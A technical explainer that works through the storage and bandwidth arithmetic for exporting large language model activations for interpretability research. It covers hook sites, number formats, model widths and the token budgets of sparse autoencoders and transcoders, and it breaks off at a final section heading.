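# Storage and bandwidth arithmetic for exporting frontier language model activations

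## What is being exported, and why does anyone need so much of it?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate vectors, or lists of numbers, which the software normally discards. An activation is the vector computed for one token at one place in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, use activations as their raw data.

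Exporting activations means recording these vectors while the model runs and sending them to storage outside the machines that run it. A single vector is easy to record, but several of the main interpretability methods use activations from billions of tokens, and each vector takes up thousands of times more space than its token. The size of an export is the product of four numbers: the length of each vector, the number of bytes per entry, the number of places in the model where the researcher records them, and the number of tokens.

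### How a token becomes a vector

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives the text as a list of integers. The vocabulary also has a few entries with no text of their own, such as the markers for the beginning and end of a sequence, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling models through their activations, includes in its definition. Projects may leave these out of their data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large release of interpretability tools for Google's Gemma 2 models, recorded activations for ordinary tokens but not for the markers or padding.

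The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of fixed length that it learned in training. The vector then passes through a stack of layers: dozens of them, and in some very large models more than a hundred. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. If h is the vector for one token as it enters a layer, then, in the simplified form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field:

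h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

(The attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, and both lines leave out normalisation steps that rescale the vectors.) After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to. Other papers call it the hidden state or, confusingly, the embedding. The model's width, written d, is the number of values in the residual stream for one token. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and the published widths of very large models mostly fall between about 7,000 and 20,000. Since the layers all add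 to one stream, the width stays the same throughout the model, and a recording after layer 50 takes exactly as much space as one after layer 5.

### Where to record

A hook site is a place in the network where a researcher records activations. It takes its name from the programming term "hook", which here means a small function, attached to part of the network, that copies out the vector each time that part runs. Four sites in a layer are in common use.

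| Site | What the vector holds | Values per token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | The attention block's result, before or after its last matrix multiplication | d after it; number of heads × head size before it |
| MLP input | The residual stream after attention, usually normalised | d |
| MLP output | What the MLP block adds to the stream | d |
| Residual stream | The running sum at the end of the layer | d |

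An attention block runs many heads in parallel, so its output has two possible sizes, depending on whether it is recorded before or after the last matrix. Lieberum and colleagues took the heads' results before the last matrix and joined them into one vector, whose length is often close to d but need not equal it. They also recorded the MLP output and the residual stream, for a total of three sites per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept these sites for the newer Gemma 3 models and added the MLP input. Recordings made before and after a normalisation step are different datasets, even though they take up the same space, so whoever requests an export has to name the exact spot.

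Elhage and colleagues say an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so recording those neurons would take four times the storage. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle-layer residual stream for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because the stream's smaller size meant their training took less compute.

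### What researchers train on the vectors

Researchers look for directions in the residual stream that correspond to something recognisable, because there is little point in reading it entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the best-known tool for finding such directions without deciding in advance what they should be. It is a small network that rebuilds an activation x from a few entries of a large learned dictionary:

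f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns the d values of x into a much longer list f, in which the function σ sets nearly every entry to zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up one stored direction for each nonzero entry. Lieberum and colleagues train their version to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the number of nonzero entries in f. Each dictionary entry is called a latent (many papers say "feature"). Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. An SAE's input vector is also its target, so it needs one recorded vector per token.

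A transcoder has the same two-part design, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It therefore describes what the MLP does, whereas an SAE describes only what is present at one site. A transcoder needs two recorded vectors per layer, both from the same token.

The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, extends this to the whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained one in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training needs the MLP inputs and outputs of every layer for the same tokens, which is 200 vectors per token in a model with 100 layers. The model computes all of these anyway. Ameisen and colleagues note that collecting activations from all layers takes the same amount of computation as collecting from one, but the network traffic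 grows in proportion to the number of layers.

### Why billions of tokens

An SAE has to learn many weights without labels. With a model of width 10,000 and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, a dictionary size that Lieberum and colleagues often used, each latent has 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights. The SAE therefore has about 2.6 billion weights in all.

Most latents are also rarely active. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 of about 33.5 million latents were active on the average token. A typical latent is therefore active once in every 110,000 tokens or more, so collecting a thousand examples takes more than 110 million tokens. Latents for unusual subjects need far more. In the same SAE, 65% of the latents never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of these may represent very rare things and would need more tokens to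 appear, but Barez and colleagues attribute dead latents largely to poor starting values and badly tuned penalties, which more tokens would not obviously fix.

Training practice raises the token count further. Templeton and colleagues passed over their data only once, so every additional training step needed new tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their smallest dictionaries and 16 billion for their largest. These were choices, not measured minimums. In *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) expect users to write an activation cache (a stored dataset of activations) once and read it many times. A cache reused for several passes can hold fewer tokens. They trained a CLT on a model of about one billion parameters with 300 million tokens, and they estimate that even training at that scale usually requires several terabytes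 of storage.

Older, simpler methods need comparatively little activation data. A linear probe is a classifier that detects one chosen property in an activation, such as whether a statement is true. The probe in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for controlling models, has one weight for each of the activation's d values and learns these weights from examples labelled positive or negative. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its output. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of such techniques, describes this as the usual form of steering. One common way to obtain a steering vector is to average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it.

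In both cases the researcher estimates about d numbers from labelled examples. Ten thousand examples would be generous for one concept. With one vector per example, a width of 10,000 and two bytes per value, the activations take up 200 megabytes, which is easy to send over an ordinary connection. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for may need nothing more, and Barez and colleagues consider probes the more direct tool in that case. Large exports are for people who want to find out what a model represents without listing the possibilities beforehand.

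### Bytes, bits and petabytes

The space that a vector takes depends on the number format of its entries.

| Format | Bytes per value | One vector of width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 4 | 40 kB |
| bf16 or fp16 | 2 | 20 kB |
| int8 | 1 | 10 kB |
| int4 | ½ | 5 kB |

The "fp" formats and bf16 are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and the rest for the scale. Large models mostly compute in bf16, which covers the same range of magnitudes as fp32 with fewer digits. The fp16 format has more digits than bf16 but a narrower range. The integer formats allow only 256 levels (int8) or 16 levels (int4), so the file must also include scale factors to convert the levels back into ordinary values. Draye and colleagues offer int8 storage and keep one scale factor per layer with each chunk of data. Lieberum and colleagues stored everything in 32-bit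 precision, which takes twice as much space as bf16.

Storage is measured in two systems of units, and the gap between them grows with each larger unit, which causes trouble at this scale. A kibibyte (KiB) is 1,024 bytes, 2.4% more than a kilobyte (kB), which is 1,000 bytes. A pebibyte (PiB) is 2⁵⁰ bytes, about 12.6% more than a petabyte (PB), which is 10¹⁵ bytes. Gemma Scope saved roughly 20 PiB of activations to disk, or about 22.5 PB.

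Engineers rate network links in bits per second but measure files in bytes, which are eight bits each. A link of 10 gigabits per second (10 Gbit/s) therefore carries at most 1.25 gigabytes per second. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to train one SAE on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without waiting for data. Sending the same stream over a network would need at least 8.6 Gbit/s.

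Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. Each token of text can be stored as an ID number, which takes two bytes for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens and commonly four bytes for a larger one. In a model of width 10,000, the activation of one token at one site takes 20,000 bytes in bf16, which is 5,000 to 10,000 times as much. Eight billion tokens of text fit into 32 GB at most, about the capacity of a cheap memory card, while their activations at that one site fill 160 TB.

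### Who would ask for an export

Anyone who can run the model can avoid this by keeping the text, which is small, and harvesting the activations (running the model over the text and recording them) whenever they need them. Staff at an AI company may still save activations to disk, as Ameisen and colleagues did, but the data then stays on the company's own systems. An outside researcher can do the same on rented machines with a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

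Researchers need exported activations when they cannot run the model themselves, usually because a company keeps the weights private. Templeton and colleagues, for example, describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons, and they did not report its size. Lieberum and colleagues complained in 2024 that much of the SAE work on modern models concerned proprietary ones, which made it hard for others to build on. Even a model with public weights can be too big for the machines that a university group can afford. In either case, the researcher sends or agrees on a text, and whoever runs the model sends back the vectors, which take up kilobytes per token compared with a few bytes per token for the text.

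Anyone who receives raw activation vectors can learn the model's width by counting the entries in one. With only a cache of these vectors, a researcher can train an SAE and measure its reconstruction error, but can't test how the reconstructions affect the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues ran this test by putting an SAE's reconstructions back into the running model and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The test needs the weights, so the company would have to run it. The company could instead train the SAE itself, where the model runs, and send out only the finished dictionary.

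## How many bytes does one token produce?

Vectors from different hook sites can differ in length, so the size of one token's export is a sum over the sites:

bytes per token = Σ over recorded sites (values at the site × bytes per value)

When every site has the model's width d and the same number format, one token produces (number of sites) × d × (bytes per value) bytes. The number of parameters (the weights a model learns in training) does not appear in the formula, and some of the models with the most parameters are fairly narrow.

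Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which Meta released in July 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One vector takes 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes in bf16. Saving the residual stream after every layer takes 126 × 32,768 = 4,128,768 bytes per token, or about 4.13 MB. Saving three sites per layer, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope, would take about 12.4 MB.

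| Sites in Llama 3.1 405B | Vectors per token | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 1 | 32,768 bytes | 65,536 bytes |
| Residual stream after every layer | 126 | 4.13 MB | 8.26 MB |
| MLP input and output at every layer | 252 | 8.26 MB | 16.5 MB |
| Three sites at every layer | 378 | 12.4 MB | 24.8 MB |

Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text, so the three-site export in bf16 comes to roughly 3 MB per character.

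### Sites of different sizes

Multiplying by three works for Llama 3.1 405B because all three sites happen to have 16,384 values, the model's width. The attention output before its last matrix has as many values as the number of heads times the head size. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast language models can generate text, lists 128 heads of size 128 for this model, which gives 16,384. GPT-3's 96 heads of size 128 also match its width of 12,288.

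In newer designs, these lengths no longer match. DeepSeek V3 also has 128 heads of size 128, but its width is only 7,168, so the vector before the last matrix is 2.3 times as long as the one after it. The gap is much larger in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 128 heads of size 512, or 65,536 values, and the same width of 7,168, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model shortens the 65,536-value vector in two steps, first to 16,384 values and then to 7,168. A researcher who asks for "the attention output" of one layer could receive 131,072, 32,768 or 14,336 bytes per token in bf16, depending on which of these three vectors is saved.

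Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 hidden values, 3.25 times the model's width. Recording them at every layer would take 13.4 MB per token, more than the three Gemma Scope sites combined.

In many of the largest open-weight models, the MLP is made up of small networks called experts. Such a mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its experts for each token, whereas a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 experts in nearly every layer. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, each token goes through eight selected experts and one shared expert, each with 2,048 internal values. That makes 18,432 values per layer, or 2.6 times the model's width. The file also has to list which eight experts ran, because the same position in the vector means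 something different in each expert.

| Values per token in one layer | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 16,384 | 7,168 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention output before the last matrix | 16,384 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 65,536 |
| Inside of the MLP | 53,248 | 18,432 | 55,296 | 21,504 |

(The 8,192 for Kimi K2 assumes that its 64 heads have size 128, as in DeepSeek V3, which uses the same type of attention. The last row leaves out the one dense layer in each of the two Kimi models.)

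Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's 2026 model, runs 16 selected experts and two shared experts per token. Each expert has 3,072 intermediate values, so the MLP's interior is nearly eight times as wide as the residual stream. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the selected experts receive a shortened input vector of 3,584 values, while the shared experts receive all 7,168.

Some researchers may also want the model's logits, the scores it gives to every entry in the vocabulary before choosing the next token. Kimi K2.5, a later model in the same family, has 163,840 vocabulary entries, so its logits take 327,680 bytes per token in bf16, about 23 times as much as a residual stream vector. PyTorch's *TorchSpec*, an article about software for training small helper models on a large model's activations, recommends leaving out the logits because one matrix multiplication recovers them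 from the last residual vector. This requires the matrix, which is part of the model's weights.

The number of attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each token, grows with the token's position in the text, because every head has one weight for the current token and one for each token before it. For the 8,000th token, the 128 heads in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B compute about a million weights, over 60 times as many values as the residual stream has.

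### How wide are the largest models?

Published widths are in the tens of thousands for large dense models, but not for the largest open-weight models of the last two years.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Layers | Width | One vector, bf16 | Residual stream, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | dense | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 24.6 kB | 2.36 MB |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | dense | 530 billion | 105 | 20,480 | 41.0 kB | 4.30 MB |
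| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | dense | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 32.8 kB | 4.13 MB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | experts | 1 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 14.3 kB | 0.87 MB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | experts | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | 14.3 kB | 0.87 MB |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | experts | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | 14.3 kB | 1.33 MB |

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the dimensions of GPT-3, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives those of Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint model by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Kimi figures come from the model cards that Moonshot AI published with the weights, *Kimi K2 Thinking* and *Kimi K3*. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as by far the biggest open-weight model when it was released in July 2026. Its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November, also has 93 layers.

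All three mixture-of-experts models in the table are narrower than Llama 3.1 70B, which has a width of 8,192. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 284 billion parameters but a width of only 4,096, the same as Llama 3 8B.

A rough count of parameters explains the difference. In a standard dense layer, the attention block has four matrices of size d × d. The MLP has one matrix that widens the vector to 4d values and one that narrows it again, which adds 8d² weights. That makes 12d² per layer, so for the whole model:

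parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d²

The formula gives 174 billion parameters for GPT-3, 528 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG and 406 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Llama's blocks have somewhat different matrices, but their sizes add up to nearly the same number. A dense model can therefore grow only by adding layers or getting wider. A trillion-parameter dense model with 126 layers would need a width of about 25,700.

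For Kimi K2, the same formula gives 38 billion, which is close to the 32 billion parameters the model uses for any one token but far below its total of about a trillion. The rest of its parameters are in experts that the model doesn't use for that token. Developers can add experts without widening the residual stream, so a model's total parameter count is a poor predictor of the size of its activations.

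Most commercial providers do not publish the details of their architectures (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*). For closed models, a reasonable working range is therefore the one in the table, with widths from about 7,000 to 20,000. That means 14 to 41 kB per vector in bf16, and between 0.9 and 4.3 MB for the residual stream at all layers. The lower end deserves at least as much weight as the upper one, because the largest recent open models are all there. The table covers only models with published dimensions, so a closed model could fall outside this range.

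### Models with more than one residual vector

The last column of the table assumes that each token has a single running vector. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four, each with 7,168 values. Every block receives a weighted mix of the four, also with 7,168 values, and the model then spreads the block's output back over all four. Recording the mix takes 14,336 bytes per layer. Recording all four vectors takes 57,344 bytes per layer, or 3.50 MB over 61 layers, which puts this narrow model close to Llama 3.1 405B. Because the model computes the mixing weights afresh for each token, someone who has the four vectors but not the model's parameters can't work out what a block received.

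Kimi K3 has a different arrangement, which Moonshot AI calls attention residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into eight sets. The model keeps a summary of each completed set instead of passing on one sum of everything so far. The input to each attention or MLP block is a weighted mix of up to nine vectors: the summaries, the running sum within the current set and the token's original embedding.

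Each of these vectors has 7,168 values, so the size of a recording would not reveal that it came from the wrong place. *Kimi-K3 DSpark* describes a small model that guesses K3's next tokens to speed up text generation, a technique called speculative decoding. The small model uses K3's activations at five layers, which come to 71,680 bytes per token in bf16. Users are told to record these activations after the mixing step and before the normalisation that follows, because vectors from another point would not match the ones it was trained on.

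### Comparing the export with the weights

In Kimi K2, the residual stream for one token takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per site, or 61 × 14,336 ≈ 874 kB for all layers. According to PyTorch, the weights of Kimi K2.5, which has the same width and also about a trillion parameters, take up roughly 575 GB. The activations would take up more space than the weights after about 660,000 tokens, which is roughly five novels of text at four characters per token.

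| Model | Size of weights | Tokens to match it, one site | Tokens to match it, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 25 million | 196,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 575 GB | 40 million | 660,000 |
| Kimi K3 | at least 1.4 TB | 98 million | 1.05 million |

The table counts Llama's weights at two bytes each. Moonshot AI stores most of the weights in its models in 4-bit formats, so a trillion parameters fit into 575 GB. The figure for K3 is a minimum, because some of its weights use more than four bits.

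A dense model has about 12 × layers × d² weights, where d is the model's width, and its residual stream has layers × d values per token. If both use the same number format, the number of layers cancels out, and the export is as large as the weights after about 12d tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 12 × 16,384 ≈ 197,000 tokens, about the length of one long novel. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens to reach this point because they have far more weights for the same width.

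Training an SAE takes activations from billions of tokens, so the training data is many times larger than the model's weights even when the activations come from a single site. A company concerned only with size would do better to send the weights.

### Token IDs, positions and scale factors

The vectors are of little use without a record of which token each belongs to. PyTorch's article has a worked example for Kimi K2.5 with four vectors per token, three from intermediate layers and one from the end of the model. Each token therefore produces 4 × 7,168 × 2 = 57,344 bytes of activations, plus an 8-byte token ID. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the activations take 7.5 GB (the article gives 7.0 because it uses binary units) and the IDs take about 1 MB, or 0.014% as much.

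A large harvest has to store a little more than the token IDs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking with software built for serving many users at once. This software batches tokens from unrelated texts together and cuts long texts into chunks, so the order in which the vectors arrive doesn't show where they came from. Goodfire therefore stored sequence IDs, token offsets and chunk indices with the activations. Even if these three numbers and the token ID took 8 bytes each and were stored for every token, they would add 32 bytes per token, which is 0.2% of one Kimi K2 vector and 0.004% of the residual stream at all layers. Goodfire attached them to whole stretches of text, which takes even less space.

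Scale factors, which the integer formats need, can take up more space. One 4-byte factor for each int8 vector of Kimi K2 adds less than 0.1%, but some 4-bit formats store a one-byte factor for every 32 values. Those values take up 16 bytes, so the factors add 6.25%, which is worth including in an estimate.

A badly placed hook can waste far more space than any of this. Kimi K2 Thinking is too big for one graphics processor (GPU), so Goodfire split each layer's work across eight. Each GPU computes a partial result, and once these are combined, all eight hold the same complete vector. A hook that saves all eight copies writes 114,688 bytes per token instead of 14,336.

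## How many tokens and layers do the methods need, and what is the total?

The size of an export depends mostly on the research method, which determines how many sites to record and how much text the model has to process. The calculations below assume bf16 and use Llama 3.1 405B as an example of a wide model and Kimi K2 as an example of a narrow one.

### Sites for each method

Besides SAEs and transcoders, some researchers train crosscoders, which rebuild the vectors from several sites with one shared list of latents. This lets them follow a concept from one layer to another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A crosscoder can also cover more sites, and the figures in the table below are based on four layers.

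A suite is a collection of SAEs that one group trains and releases together. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers the residual stream after every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers three sites in every layer of two smaller Qwen models: the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers four sites in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

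| Method | Vectors per token | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or single SAE | 1 | 32.8 kB | 14.3 kB |
| Transcoder | 2 | 65.5 kB | 28.7 kB |
| Crosscoder over four layers | 4 | 131 kB | 57.3 kB |
| SAE suite, residual stream only | 1 per layer | 4.13 MB | 0.87 MB |
| CLT | 2 per layer | 8.26 MB | 1.75 MB |
| SAE suite, three sites | 3 per layer | 12.4 MB | 2.62 MB |

Several SAEs can be trained on the same recording, so a release often has more SAEs than sites. The extra SAEs don't increase the amount of data exported. *Llama Scope* has 256 SAEs for its 128 sites. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of models that generate text by gradually removing noise, a typical set of 36 SAEs needs recordings from only six layers, because each layer has six SAEs that differ in how many latents may be active at once.

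### Token budgets in real projects

Probes need the fewest tokens, from thousands to a few million. The activations for a million tokens at one site take up 33 GB for Llama 3.1 405B and 14 GB for Kimi K2, and either set fits on a memory stick.

The smallest SAE budgets are not much larger. Delisle and Tan recorded activations for 5 million tokens at the middle layer of each of ten models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They drew 20,000 batches of 4,096 activations from this set, so training used each activation about 16 times on average. They were studying whether the same latents reappear when training starts from different random values, which doesn't require the best possible dictionary.

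Many studies of models with up to 9 billion parameters use between 100 million and one billion tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used about 100 million, then repeated the training on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 300 million and found that its main results did not depend on the number of tokens. *DLM-Scope* used 150 million tokens for Llama 3 8B and three other models. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used about 266 million tokens of chatbot replies at one layer of Qwen2.5 7B. It also tested an SAE trained on one average vector per reply, which needed only 4.7 million samples over three passes. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used exactly one billion tokens at one layer of Qwen3.5 9B.

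For Qwen-Scope, Alibaba Cloud reports using 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the Qwen models' training data. If each of the seven models received that many, their residual streams, across 272 layers in total, would take up about 0.9 PB. The widest model, Qwen3.5 27B, would account for more than a third of that. *Llama Scope* gives no token count but states that saving activations in advance takes about 2 TB. At 8 kB per vector, that is enough for about 240 million tokens, presumably at one position in the model.

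He and colleagues used a larger sample, 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and set aside 90% of it for training, which gives at most 9 billion tokens per site.

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 used the most tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but for widths between 7,168 and 20,480, the activations would take up 0.6 to 1.6 PB.

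| Model | Sites | Tokens per site | Size in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 5 million | 82 GB |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 266 million | 1.9 TB |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 150 million | 7.4 TB |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1 | 1 billion | 8.2 TB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | about 240 million | about 250 TB |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 500 million | 328 TB |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 40 billion | 0.6 to 1.6 PB |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84 | up to 9 billion | up to 3.1 PB |

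(The last column is the calculated size of all the vectors, whether or not the project ever had them on disk at the same time.)

Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in the table, has the largest total. Its width is only 2,048, but He and colleagues recorded 84 sites and had billions of tokens for each.

### Do larger dictionaries need more tokens?

These budgets don't show how many tokens an SAE needs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measured this for Llama 3.1 8B by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how many different activations the SAE saw. For example, an SAE with 1.28 billion training examples could see 1.28 billion different activations once each, or 10 million 128 times each.

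They judged each SAE mainly by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions reproduce. Explained variance rose quickly as the number of distinct activations grew, then levelled off. After that, repeating old activations worked almost as well as adding new ones.

| Latents in the dictionary | Different activations needed | One site of Llama 3.1 405B | One site of Kimi K2 |
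|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20–40 million | 0.7–1.3 TB | 0.3–0.6 TB |
| 32,000 | 40–80 million | 1.3–2.6 TB | 0.6–1.1 TB |
| 64,000 | 80–160 million | 2.6–5.2 TB | 1.1–2.3 TB |
| 128,000 | 160–320 million | 5.2–10.5 TB | 2.3–4.6 TB |

The first two columns show Koriagin and colleagues' results for their largest training budget, and the other two apply the same counts to the wider models. Each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the number of different activations needed, which was between 1,200 and 2,500 per latent.

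Repetition has a limit because it can't supply anything that the recording lacks. If something occurs in a fraction p of all tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a recording of U tokens is

(1 − p)^U

For something that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this gives a 95% chance of missing it in 5 million tokens and a 5% chance in 300 million. The true chance of missing it is higher, because a rare subject tends to appear many times in a few documents and not at all in the rest.

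Explained variance is a lenient measure here, because a latent for something so rare hardly affects the average. Koriagin and colleagues accepted an SAE if its explained variance was within 0.005 of the best. When they halved this tolerance at a training budget of 640 million, three of the four dictionary sizes needed twice as many activations. Automatic scores for how well a language model could explain the latents took two to four times as many activations to approach their best values, although the differences were small. The type of text also mattered. A dictionary of 32,000 latents needed 80 million activations from mathematical text but 40 million from Python code. A careful researcher might therefore ask for several times the amounts in the table, which would still be far below 8 billion tokens.

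The evidence is less consistent for very large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly with the 0.65th power of the number of latents for GPT-4, so doubling the dictionary takes only about 57% more tokens. Templeton and colleagues also found that as their computing budget rose, the best number of training steps increased somewhat more slowly than the best number of latents.

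These two results concern the total number of activations used in training, whereas Koriagin and colleagues counted only distinct ones. The trends can't both continue forever, because an SAE can't be trained on more distinct activations than total activations. Gao and colleagues expect their trend to break at some point, since the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

The choice of trend makes a large difference for a dictionary of 16 million latents, which is 128 times the largest that Koriagin and colleagues tested. If the number of different activations needed grows in proportion to dictionary size, this dictionary would need 20 to 41 billion, a range that includes the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used. If the number grows as dictionary size to the power of 0.65, the dictionary would need 4 to 7 billion.

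### Do larger models need more tokens?

Larger models seem to need more tokens because they need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family required more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. *ScopeSAE* found 433 interpretable latents in a model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in one with 8 billion, using about 100 million tokens for each.

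It is less clear whether a larger model needs more tokens for a dictionary of the same size. Koriagin and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the benefit of new activations levelled off in all three. These models are all far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2, so any token budget for those two is an extrapolation.

### The totals

The grid uses two token budgets, 300 million and 8 billion. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on 300 million tokens, which is also near the top of the range that Koriagin and colleagues found for 128,000 latents. Eight billion is in the middle of the range for Gemma Scope.

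| What the export contains | Llama 3.1 405B, 300 million tokens | Llama 3.1 405B, 8 billion tokens | Kimi K2, 300 million tokens | Kimi K2, 8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site (SAE) | 9.8 TB | 262 TB | 4.3 TB | 115 TB |
| Two sites in one layer (transcoder) | 19.7 TB | 524 TB | 8.6 TB | 229 TB |
| Four layers (crosscoder) | 39.3 TB | 1.05 PB | 17.2 TB | 459 TB |
| Residual stream, every layer | 1.24 PB | 33.0 PB | 262 TB | 7.0 PB |
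| MLP input and output, every layer (CLT) | 2.48 PB | 66.1 PB | 525 TB | 14.0 PB |
| Three sites, every layer | 3.72 PB | 99.1 PB | 787 TB | 21.0 PB |

The last row assumes that the attention output is recorded after the attention block's last matrix. For Kimi K2, recording it before that matrix would raise the figure from 21.0 PB to 22.0 PB.

The 2.48 PB for a CLT on Llama 3.1 405B is probably a low estimate, because the 300 million tokens were for a model with about one billion parameters, and a CLT for a much larger model would presumably have more latents to train. With OpenAI's 40 billion tokens, every figure in the 8-billion columns would be five times as large, so three sites per layer would take almost 500 PB for Llama 3.1 405B.

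### Which factor matters most?

For a fixed number of tokens, the number of sites matters most. Going from one layer to all of them multiplies the export by 126 for Llama 3.1 405B and by 61 for Kimi K2, and recording three sites per layer triples it again. The two models differ in width by a factor of 2.3. The number format matters much less than the number of sites, since even going from fp32 to int4 saves only a factor of eight, before counting scale factors. With 8 billion tokens, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B at all layers would take 8.3 PB in int4, which is still 31 times as much as one layer in bf16.

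Token budgets vary even more than site counts, from 5 million to 40 billion in the projects above. Much of that variation comes from the size of the dictionary and the purpose of the study. For a dictionary of 128,000 latents, going from 8 billion tokens to 160 million would shrink the export by a factor of 50, to 5.2 TB for one site of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.66 PB for the residual stream across all layers.

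A researcher who wants a smaller export should therefore first decide which layers the study needs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* used four layers for its multi-layer experiments, at about 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the model's depth. Exporting four layers of Llama 3.1 405B would reduce the total for 8 billion tokens from 33 PB to about 1 PB.

### One layer at a time, or all at once

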